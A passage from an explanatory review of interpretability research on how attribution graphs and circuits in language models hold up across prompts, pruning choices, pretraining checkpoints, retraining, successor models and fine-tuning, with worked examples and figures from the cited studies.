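where A² covers the two-step chains, A³ the three-step chains, and so on.

An attribution graph applies to a single prompt because its attention patterns and error nodes come from that prompt. Rewording the prompt changes the attention patterns, so it requires a new graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to features that promote the word "Austin". It also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so one graph can contain both a reasoning step and a shortcut.

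### How much of the model a graph captures

Error nodes receive no input, so any path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature F and 40% from an error node, and F gets half of its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt, which here is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. The completeness score is more lenient, because it averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. Here it is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.6, or 0.56.

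Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and reached a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 before pruning. Their default pruning removes about 90% of nodes and lowers completeness by about 20%. When they ran the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks without error nodes or frozen attention, its most likely next token matched the model's on 50% of test prompts.

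Omitting attention is a more serious limitation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the right option is "(B) 1945". The graph shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to the token "B", but not how it identified the option with the right year. Similarly, a graph of an IOI prompt would show the name reaching the output but not how the S-inhibition heads led the model to choose it.

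Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also warn that a safety audit that used these methods and found nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

A graph does not necessarily follow the steps that the model takes. For the same model and the same analogy prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the real model. The graphs predicted the effects fairly well one layer later, but the errors grew quickly over further layers. Since a transcoder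 learns to imitate one version of a model, updating the model can also make the transcoder's graphs less accurate.

Feature splitting also makes it harder to compare graphs across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features seemed to become narrower as the transcoder grew. Two prompts can therefore use the same mechanism through different features, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the number of features two graphs share as a lower bound on how much the mechanism generalises.

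### Pruning the same graph in different ways

Even when the prompt, model and transcoder are fixed, the analyst must still choose how much to prune the graph. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned graphs of short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using nine combinations of node and edge thresholds for each graph. The average Jaccard index between two prunings of the same graph was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. An index of 0.35 between graphs of two wordings of a prompt could therefore result from different thresholds alone.

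Parekh keeps only the edges that survive every combination of node and edge thresholds. If one combination were the strictest on both thresholds, the surviving edges would be the same ones that combination keeps by itself. Parekh therefore crosses the thresholds, so that one pruning keeps few nodes and many edges while another keeps many nodes and few edges.

The latest version of *CIRCUS* reports that this consensus circuit is 28 times smaller than the union of all the prunings and retains 86% of the full graph's influence. Its advantage held on 94% of the Gemma prompts and 95% of the Llama prompts, and also on 50 reasoning tasks in arithmetic, common sense and science. The share of influence retained also helps identify answers that a person should check. It flagged 90% of the answers that needed checking (recall), and 78% of the answers it flagged did need checking (precision).

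These percentages come from a comparison in the March version, where the consensus retained more influence than an equal number of the top-ranked edges from the union on 47 of 50 Gemma prompts and 19 of 20 Llama prompts. The consensus beat random edges from the union on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts. "Influence retained" is the sum of the sizes of the edges in the graph, so it doesn't measure an effect on the model.

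Parekh tested how the consensus features affect the output by patching them from one prompt into another with a different answer, on 20 prompts. This moved the output towards the first prompt's answer by 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features and 34.2 for all the features in the union. The consensus features therefore affect the output, but little more than half as much as the union does.

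The consensus removes variation caused by the analyst's thresholds, but it does not show whether the same edges would appear for a reworded prompt or with a different transcoder.

### Graphs of a concept instead of a token

An attribution graph normally explains why the model produced a particular next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) instead traces graphs to the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations. If θ is the probe's direction and x the residual stream, the score is the dot product θ·x, and the graph shows which features raise it. The four concepts studied were toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

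Tracing a probe's score instead of the next token produces a different path on the same prompt. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, ablating the features found only in the probe's graph cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating the features found only in the token's graph changed the next token every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the probe-only features changed the next token on 25% of prompts. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model recognised something harmful could therefore miss the relevant path entirely by tracing only the model's answer.

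Palit and colleagues then compared the probe graphs of 100 prompts per concept. Most features varied, but the features that best predicted the probe's score, which the paper calls a shared core, appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. I think this is weaker evidence of a shared core than it sounds, because a feature that appears on only a few prompts can't predict the score across many, so choosing the best predictors already favours common features. The random baseline is also low because most features are inactive on most prompts.

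A feature can appear on many prompts about a concept without being specific to that concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared on 87 of 100 prompts but fired almost equally on positive and negative ones, so it probably detects film reviews. Another feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no simple recall prompts, but it responds to the form of a comparison question ("formal or casual"). Both features would make a graph look stable as long as the evaluator kept using the same kind of prompt.

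The paper also reports an index of about 0.9 between graphs traced to neighbouring layers, using one prompt per concept. Because the residual stream carries most information forward unchanged, a graph traced to one layer should contain nearly everything in the graph traced to the layer before it. The figure therefore isn't evidence that the path is stable across prompts.

### Grouping features by what they do

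Anthropic's researchers deal with feature splitting by manually grouping related features into supernodes. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) automates this step. A language model writes variations of the original prompt (the "probes" of the title, which are not linear probes), and the program records where each feature fires on them. Fixed rules then sort the features into three types: those that detect a word or concept, those that respond to a relationship such as "capital of", and those that promote a particular next word. Features that behave consistently across the variations end up in the same group.

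Birardi compared the Dallas prompt with the same prompt about Oakland, using Gemma-2-2B. Of the 39 features selected for Dallas, 25 showed the same activation pattern for Oakland and 14 did not. In the 26-layer model, the average layer was 6.3 for the features that transferred and 16.4 for the others. Birardi takes this as a sign that early layers build general structure and late layers specialise in the output. But the comparison used only one pair of prompts and relied on hand-tuned rules, so it is still a hypothesis that the layer difference holds for other tasks.

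The 14 failures also aren't evidence of an unstable mechanism, because most are features such as "say Austin" that should be inactive when the answer is Sacramento. All seven feature groups that represent the shared wording transferred, and none of the eight tied to a particular place did. A researcher who requires the same features in both prompts would conclude that a third of the path had disappeared, whereas one who compares roles would find that both prompts have a step that identifies the state and a step that names its capital.

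Birardi measured only activations, but Lindsey and colleagues had tested the same idea causally in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". The later steps worked with the substituted features, which is much better evidence of a shared path than the number of features two graphs share.

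## Further pretraining and retraining from scratch

Most of the evidence so far comes from varying the prompts, the sample or the method while keeping the model fixed, but developers also change their models. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, can run to trillions of tokens, and a path that exists partway through may be gone by the end. A developer may also replace the model with one trained from new random weights.

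### Circuits during Pythia's training

Tigges and colleagues carried out the main study of continued training, using EleutherAI's Pythia models. EleutherAI saved each model 154 times, ten of them in the first 512 training steps and most of the rest every 1,000 steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the whole run covers about 300 billion. At every checkpoint of the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and a pronoun task, in which "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he".

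Models of different sizes learned these tasks after similar amounts of training and rarely got worse at them afterwards, but the heads responsible kept changing. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, so an analysis that identified it as a name mover at 20 billion tokens would no longer have held at 40 billion. Head 5.9 was the model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may keep performance steady during such changes, but they didn't test this.

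### How the three steps kept their importance

To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M does IOI. Its circuit has the same three steps as GPT-2 small's: detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it and copying the other name. But Pythia-160M detects the repeated name with induction heads alone, whereas GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia models also use duplicate token heads. The last step differs too, because of copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that is already in the prompt and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small they lower the score of the correct name, but in Pythia they lower the score of the repeated one, which helps the name movers.

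At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues then looked for whichever heads had these roles at that time. For the last two steps, a head had to pass a test of its behaviour and also lower the logit difference when corrupted. They used path patching to measure every head's effect on the next step, and calculated

share = Σ |effect of heads with the expected role| / Σ |effect of all heads that feed the next step|

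Suppose two S-inhibition heads affect the name movers by 1.2 and 0.6, and the effects of all other earlier heads add up to 0.9. The S-inhibition heads' share of the total effect is 1.8/2.7, or 67%. If a different head takes over from one of them with the same effect, the share stays at 67%, because the measure groups heads by role.

They calculated the shares for Pythia-160M at every checkpoint after the circuit had formed, and for the larger models at about a third of them. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. No share shifted dramatically when heads changed function.

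This is good evidence against a sudden switch to a different algorithm, but the measure would miss some slower changes. At a share of 50%, half of the effect comes from heads with no known role. The last step pools name movers with copy suppression heads, so a model could move from copying the right name to suppressing the wrong one without changing the share. The test for the first step is also lenient, because a head only needs an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, and some heads would have one by chance. However, Tigges and colleagues also inspected the attention patterns by hand.

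### How much the circuits changed

The circuits' components changed more than the steps they carried out. Tigges and colleagues calculated the Jaccard index between each checkpoint's components and those of earlier checkpoints, then smoothed the results. Larger models had higher overlap and fewer sharp drops, but in the pronoun task, large changes still occurred late in training. The number of components also fluctuated, with no clear pattern by model or task.

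Some of the advantage of larger models may come from how the index is calculated. Their circuits had more components (the correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task), and replacing one component lowers the index less in a large circuit.

Circuits also grew more similar to the final circuit as training went on, even though components were still swapping in and out at every checkpoint. Any gradual drift would produce this trend, because later checkpoints have less time to change before the final one, so it doesn't show that the circuit was settling. The similarity rose more smoothly when edges were weighted by their scores, so much of the swapping probably involved components near the cutoff for inclusion.

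*Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern for whole blocks, using six training runs of Pythia-160M and one of OLMo-2 7B. The blocks ranked in much the same order at nearby checkpoints by how sensitive the model was to bypassing them. The size of the response changed a great deal, but mostly at a minority of positions.

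### Reuse across prompts falls in OLMo-2-1B

Li and Subramani got a seemingly opposite result. They followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, through roughly 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, more than ten times as many as Pythia was trained on. At ten checkpoints, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit of 27 components for each of 500 prompts per task. To measure reuse, they counted a component as shared only if it appeared in at least 95% of the prompts' circuits, rather than the 50% they used for finished models.

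Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and then fell mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, reuse was 19% to 26% for IOI, 7% to 19% for addition, and at most 15% for the other tasks. On the logic task, no component met the threshold at 4 trillion tokens.

The two studies measure different things. The Jaccard index that Tigges and colleagues used compares a circuit for the whole task at one checkpoint with the same task's circuit at another. Reuse compares the circuits of different prompts at a single checkpoint. Suppose a circuit consists of only a name mover, and head Q does that job on every prompt. A second head, R, can then take over in two ways:

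| | Reuse, before and after | Jaccard index between the task circuits before and after | Share of the effect from name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R takes over on half of the prompts | 100%, then 0% | 0.5 | Unchanged |
| R takes over on every prompt | 100%, then 100% | 0 | Unchanged |

Reuse can therefore collapse while the algorithm stays the same, and it can stay perfect even when the set of heads changes completely. The handover from head 4.6 in Pythia-160M may be closer to the second row, and the decline in reuse in OLMo may be closer to the first. These results can't confirm this, because the studies used different models and had only the IOI task in common. Calculating reuse on the Pythia checkpoints would show whether it declines there too.

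The early peak in OLMo is also weak evidence that the model began with stable mechanisms. For most of the main stage, its accuracy was close to guessing on addition, the school science questions and the colour questions. A circuit for a task the model can't do doesn't explain a capability. High reuse at that point may mean only that a barely trained model relies on the same few blocks for any prompt.

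The last two checkpoints come from two separate final phases. In each, the developers trained the model on about 51 billion tokens of curated data while lowering the learning rate. Although each phase added little more than 1% to the length of the run, accuracy on the colour questions rose from 38% to 98%, and reuse on that task rose to 30–33%. On IOI, reuse fell to 7%. Li and Subramani also ablated a larger IOI circuit, built from the top 30% of components. Until the end of the main stage, the model lost 50% to 70% of its normal accuracy beyond the loss from ablating random components. After training on the curated data, this extra loss was 9% to 13%.

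These necessity figures are noisy because the model has only 272 components and removing random ones does considerable damage. IOI was also one of the two tasks on which accuracy changed most during training. Even so, the number of extra tokens seems to be a poor predictor of how much a circuit has changed, since a short phase on unusual data altered the IOI results more than the trillions of ordinary tokens before it.

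### Training the same architecture again

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked whether training the same architecture on the same data from different random seeds produces the same attention heads. They trained 26 variants of a GPT-style model, ranging from 2 layers and 7 million parameters to GPT-2 small, with 50 seeds each (5 for GPT-2 small), for a total of 1,210 models. The variants differed in depth, heads per layer, optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether they had MLP blocks.

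Since head numbers are arbitrary, they matched heads by what they attend to. They ran 100 prompts through two models and calculated the cosine similarity between the attention patterns of a head h in one and every head j in the same layer of the other. Then

stability of h = average over the other models of (highest similarity between h and any j)

If the best match for a head scores 0.9 in one model and 0.7 in another, its stability is 0.8.

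In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was typically 40% to 80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Letting a head match any layer of the other model raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match at the same depth, though middle-layer heads often matched a neighbouring layer. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small are in the eighth and ninth of its 12 layers, within the range where the least stable layer typically fell.

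The matching procedure may exaggerate the dip in the middle layers. Several heads can match the same head in the other model, so a layer of near-duplicates scores highly whichever of them the other model contains. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than middle-layer heads do. The score also has no obvious baseline, because attention weights are never negative and even unrelated heads have some similarity. In every head, for example, the first token can attend only to itself. This forced agreement counts for more in a short prompt, which may partly explain why Bali and colleagues saw stability fall sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens.

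Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, made heads more stable. Bali and colleagues tried it because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 variants with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Switching from the Adam optimizer to AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the rest of the update, clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in every variant without MLP blocks, but the gain was small in shallow models with MLP blocks. Prediction quality hardly changed, so two models can perform about equally well and still differ in how easily their heads can be found in another training run.

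The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues compared streams using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two models match in the pattern of similarities among their activations across prompts. The comparison between streams and heads is only approximate, because CKA and matched attention patterns are different scales. But the result makes sense, since the models make similar predictions and the last layers compute those predictions from the stream. It also suggests that a claim about what information the stream contains at some depth is more likely to hold after retraining than a claim about which head put it there.

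Bali and colleagues did not extract circuits. Two heads can attend to the same tokens and copy different information from them, so matching attention is at best a necessary condition for having the same role. The models with up to 8 layers were trained on only 2 billion tokens. Induction heads were first appearing in Pythia at about that point, although token counts may not be comparable between such different training runs. Heads that appear later, such as name movers, might be either more or less consistent.

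The timing of a head's appearance seems more predictable than its position. In Pythia models trained from different random seeds, Trott found that heads attending to the previous token tended to appear at around 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens), even in models of different sizes. Their positions varied considerably between seeds and even more between models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) also found similar timing in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M for heads that may help resolve ambiguous words.

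### Successor models and other families

Retraining with a new seed is a mild change because the architecture and data stay the same, whereas a developer's next model usually differs in both. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared six finished models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Four came from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen family, and the other two were versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. All six answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

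They made the corrupted prompt by swapping the two numbers, which reverses the answer. They then denoised each head at the last token and measured how much of the gap between the two prompts this restored. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to see at which layer the "yes" and "no" prompts separate in the residual stream.

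| Model | Layers | Strongest head | Share of the gap it restores | Share for the next head | First layer whose input separates "yes" from "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15.4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 13 |
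| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | about 18 |

In all four Qwen models, the answer becomes visible immediately after the layer with the strongest head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that this head, or in the two smallest models a pair of heads in the same layer, writes the "greater than" signal. The layer numbers differ, but these heads are all 61% to 67% of the way through the network. In Llama and Gemma, the prompts separate before the strongest head acts, so that head seems to pass on a signal from earlier components.

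Other evidence is less clear. Llama's strongest head leads the next one by more than Qwen2.5-7B's does, although Bhardia and colleagues say that no head in Llama or Gemma stands out sharply. Their description does fit Gemma. They also report that all four Qwen models share a branching path, in which an earlier head feeds the heads that write the signal. Path patching found such a head in the two smaller models, where its strongest edge scored 0.15 in one and 0.25 in the other. In the two larger models, no edge in their lists scored above 0.07, and the list for Qwen3-4B has head 22.6 where patching had picked out 22.5. The role of the final heads therefore looks consistent across the Qwen family, but the path leading to them is well supported in only two of the four models.

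PCA can also miss information, since a signal that accounts for little of the variation won't show up in the first two directions. A classifier trained on the layer's input would better test whether the answer was already there. Llama and Gemma were the largest of the six models and the only ones that Bhardia and colleagues list as instruction-tuned, so the study can't separate the effects of model family, size and instruction tuning.

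### Continuing a model or replacing it

When a developer continues training a model, an analyst can run the old circuit in the new checkpoint and measure its faithfulness straight away. If the circuit fails, the Pythia results suggest checking whether another head has taken over the missing role before concluding that the algorithm has changed.

When the developer replaces the model, the analyst has to search again. Even the number of heads per layer can change, as it did from 16 in Qwen2.5-3B to 32 in Qwen3-4B. The old result can still suggest what to look for, such as a head about two thirds of the way through the model that writes the outcome of the comparison. The evidence that such descriptions apply to successor models is weaker than the evidence from continued training, because it comes from one simple task in four models from a single developer. An analyst who wants to reuse an old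 path needs to find out whether the developer trained the old model further or replaced it, which the release name doesn't always indicate.

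## Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, so an analyst can run a circuit found in the base model directly in the tuned one. Developers either update all the weights (full fine-tuning) or use a method that needs fewer computing resources, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that the model adds to them.

### Early studies found the old mechanism in the tuned model

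The first detailed evidence, from 2023 and 2024, comes from models that are small by present standards. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, in which a prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and the model must name what is in one of them. They used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. They then ran the same heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B, with every other head fixed at its average output.

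| Model | Tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Fine-tuning on arithmetic improved entity tracking. In Goat-7B, the attention heads that Llama-7B already used for this task did better on their own than the full Llama-7B model. These heads also kept their roles, which are to work out the position of the correct box and retrieve the object from there.

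The test was lenient in two ways. It left all the MLP blocks intact, so it credited the circuit with any improvement in them. It also removed whole heads instead of edges, so it can't show whether the remaining heads were still connected in the same way.

When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat-7B from scratch, they found a circuit of 175 heads, which they described as roughly a superset of Llama-7B's circuit. It contains 54 of the 72 heads in Llama-7B's circuit, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.28. Some of the growth reflects the analysts' choices, because path patching has no natural cutoff and they started from 90 candidates in Llama-7B but 200 in Goat-7B. Goat-7B's circuit scored 77% in Llama-7B, 11 points more than the full Llama-7B model, which suggests that some of the added heads were useful before fine-tuning.

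Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, reached a similar conclusion in small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They either compiled a program into each model's weights or trained the model on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on a related task, such as counting a different letter from the one it originally counted. The tuned models usually kept the old computation and learned a small transformation on top of it, which the paper calls a wrapper. For example, if the new letter always occurs two more times than the old one in the tuning data, the model can count the old letter and add two.

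Removing a few weights or neurons, or training the model a little further, often restored the original behaviour. An old path can therefore survive fine-tuning even when the model's answers no longer show it.

### Tasks the model could not do before tuning

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies saw little change because they chose tasks that the base models already did well, or tuned on general data. They picked five kinds of arithmetic problem that the base model mostly got wrong:

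| Task | Before tuning | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA (rank 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting numbers up to 300 | 18.3% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 100.0% | 98.6% |

Most of the experiments used Pythia-1.4B, and they repeated the addition and subtraction task in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. They ran EAP-IG on the base model and at ten checkpoints during tuning, using problems held out from the tuning data, and each time kept the top 5% of edges by absolute score. Measured by KL divergence, these circuits recovered more than 70% of the full model's performance throughout. The model was usually wrong before tuning, so the circuit found at that point mostly reproduced wrong answers.

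To measure how much the circuit changed, they counted the components or edges that entered or left it between neighbouring checkpoints:

change rate = (1/n) Σ (number changed from checkpoint t to t + 1) / (number in the first circuit)

The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for components. Both rates fell as accuracy rose, which the paper interprets as the circuit converging.

The change rate doesn't measure the overlap between the first and last circuits, which they don't report as a number. Suppose 10 of a circuit's 100 edges are replaced at the first checkpoint and restored at the second. The change rate is 20%, although the final circuit is identical to the first.

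Edges would also change more than components in almost any comparison of this kind, because a component leaves a circuit only when it loses all of its edges. Pythia-1.4B has 408 components, and 5% of its edges is at least 4,000, so most components would probably stay in the circuit even if many edges changed. The finding that the components stayed much the same is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

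The early layers hardly changed. Edges were added and removed mainly in the middle layers, and most new components were in the middle and later layers. The circuits for the four tasks other than addition and subtraction relied more on later layers.

One experiment suggests that these changes were more than noise. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model again, giving larger LoRA matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy was 0.5 to 10.5 points higher than when they gave the larger matrices to five random layers. A comparison with five arbitrary layers from the middle of the network would have been useful, since middle layers might be the best ones to tune anyway.

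### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The pattern doesn't depend on LoRA. Under full fine-tuning, edges again changed much more than components, and the circuits settled in a similar way. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, also gave similar results. IA3, another fine-tuning method, changed the circuits less, which Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of trainable parameters. OPT-6.7B, the largest of the three models, had the highest change rates.

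Prakash and colleagues had also found that the circuits of Goat-7B (LoRA) and FLoat-7B (all weights) were very similar. Both comparisons suggest that the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning matters less than what the model learns.

### Why the studies disagree

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Prakash and colleagues tested a previously identified set of heads in fine-tuned models, whereas Wang, Hu and colleagues searched for a new circuit in each checkpoint and compared the edges. The heads could keep their functions while many of the edges between them changed. The training also differed. Arithmetic data improved entity tracking only indirectly, while Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same kind of problem that they tested.

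The model's initial ability probably matters too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this in Mistral-7B. They tuned the model on each of several tasks, together with a question-answering dataset meant to preserve its general abilities, and measured how far the circuit moved:

circuit distance = Σ |effect of the edge before tuning − effect of the edge after tuning|

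They also ran the search on two random fifths of the data and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of edge scores. Each row of the table averages their results over three tasks. The edges run between individual weight matrices, and the distances are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Accuracy before tuning | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Rank correlation between samples, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
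| Above 70% | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 100% (only prompts the model already got right) | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Below 40% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

Attention edges moved about 1.7 times as far on tasks the model was initially bad at, which supports Wang, Hu and colleagues' explanation. But the circuit also moved on prompts the model already answered correctly every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found in the current weights can't reliably guide a future update.

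The last column weakens that conclusion, because a change of sample alone would put the distance above zero. Samples also disagree most on the tasks where the circuit moved furthest. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of sampling, a researcher would need to measure the distance between two searches on the same weights, in both the base and tuned models, since Méloux and colleagues found base and tuned Llama models about equally unstable.

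The distance also varied by type of task. On two tasks that depend on manipulating text in the prompt, induction and list reversal, it averaged 1.59 for attention and 0.79 for MLPs. On two tasks that depend on recalling facts, it averaged 1.17 for attention and 0.44 for MLPs.

### Predicting the circuit before tuning

Some training methods use the base model's circuit to decide which weights to update. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, tuning only the 800 weight matrices in the base model's arithmetic circuit had no substantial advantage over tuning 800 random ones. A circuit found before fine-tuning may omit components that matter afterward.

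Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the later circuit from the weights before tuning. They first tune the model very lightly, using 1% of the data and 1% of the normal learning rate, to see in which direction the weights move. If θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for this small change, they estimate a component's attribution score after full tuning as

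score after ≈ score before + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

where S is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, and K is the number of such steps that full tuning is supposed to equal. Suppose a component scores 0.10 before tuning, one step raises the score by 0.02 at the start, and a step would raise it by 0.01 after 50 steps. The estimate is 0.10 + ½(0.02 + 0.01) × 50 = 0.85, so a component that looked unimportant in the base model would rank highly in the prediction.

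They then tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and compared the 50 highest-scoring weight matrices in the tuned model with the top 50 from the base model and the predicted top 50:

| Task | Shared by the base and tuned models | Shared by the prediction and the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 22% | 28% |
| Pronouns | 18% | 36% |
| IOI | 20% | 32% |
| Next parameter in Python documentation | 24% | 28% |

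With single neurons as units, the figures were 20% to 26% for the base model and 30% to 34% for the prediction. Mistral-7B has roughly 4,200 of these matrices, so two random sets of 50 would usually share at most one. The old circuit is therefore far better than chance, but it misses about four fifths of the list, and the prediction still misses about two thirds.

Two things make these figures hard to interpret. Chen, Zhu and Wang chose the range of K for each task by checking which values best matched the fully tuned model, so the prediction relied partly on the result it was meant to predict. They also say that the mechanism for IOI, pronouns and the documentation task was already largely intact before tuning. That is difficult to reconcile with an overlap of 18% to 24%, unless the top 50 is unstable. Running the search twice on the tuned model, with different prompts, would show how much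 overlap to expect when the model has not changed.

Using the prediction to decide how much to tune each weight matrix gave 100% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 83.5% using the base model's scores and 76.4% using random choices. Scores taken directly from the lightly tuned model gave 99.6%, so a brief trial run may be enough for most purposes.

### Reinforcement learning and safety training

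Developers also change models through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. There is less evidence on how these methods affect circuits. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) compares several models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Connections became stronger and activation patterns more varied. The stronger connections are consistent with the early view that fine-tuning enhances mechanisms the model already has. But the paper compares distributions of edge scores, which can differ greatly between two models even when the same edges rank highest.

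*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses EAP-IG to study attention heads that emerge in reasoning models during this stage of training. A circuit found before this stage can't include a head that acquired its role during it, so running the old circuit would at best show that something is missing.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) scores how components contribute to refusal in the five layers with the largest causal effect, and reports that many of the scores change sign. It takes this as evidence that training objectives change how MLP blocks contribute to refusal, strengthening some and suppressing others. The scores are gradient estimates, and the paper acknowledges that an estimate can have the opposite sign to the true effect. Some of the sign changes could therefore be estimation errors, and only activation patching can distinguish these from real changes.

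If safety training adds refusal as a thin wrapper over an ability that remains intact, further tuning on an unrelated task could remove the refusal by accident, as Jain and colleagues warn. The path for the underlying ability would then outlast the path for refusal.

### Features and transcoders after an update

A path made of features also depends on a transcoder or a similar network, and retraining it after every update takes a lot of compute. Whether the old one is still accurate enough depends partly on which weights changed. Tuning only the attention heads leaves the MLP block that a transcoder imitates unchanged, although the block may receive inputs that were rare in the transcoder's training data. If the developer tunes the MLP blocks, the transcoder imitates an outdated version of its block.

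A cross-layer transcoder is more fragile because its features help reconstruct the outputs of later MLP blocks. The inputs to those blocks also depend on the attention heads in between, so changes to those heads can make the reconstruction less accurate even if every MLP weight stays fixed.

Prakash and colleagues provide indirect evidence that features could carry over. They copied the outputs of heads in the tuned models into Llama-7B while it processed the same prompt. Copying only the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the tuned models. The base model's later layers could evidently use what the tuned heads wrote, so tuning had not moved this information into unfamiliar directions. The experiment covers one task in one family of models, and it tests heads, not MLP features.

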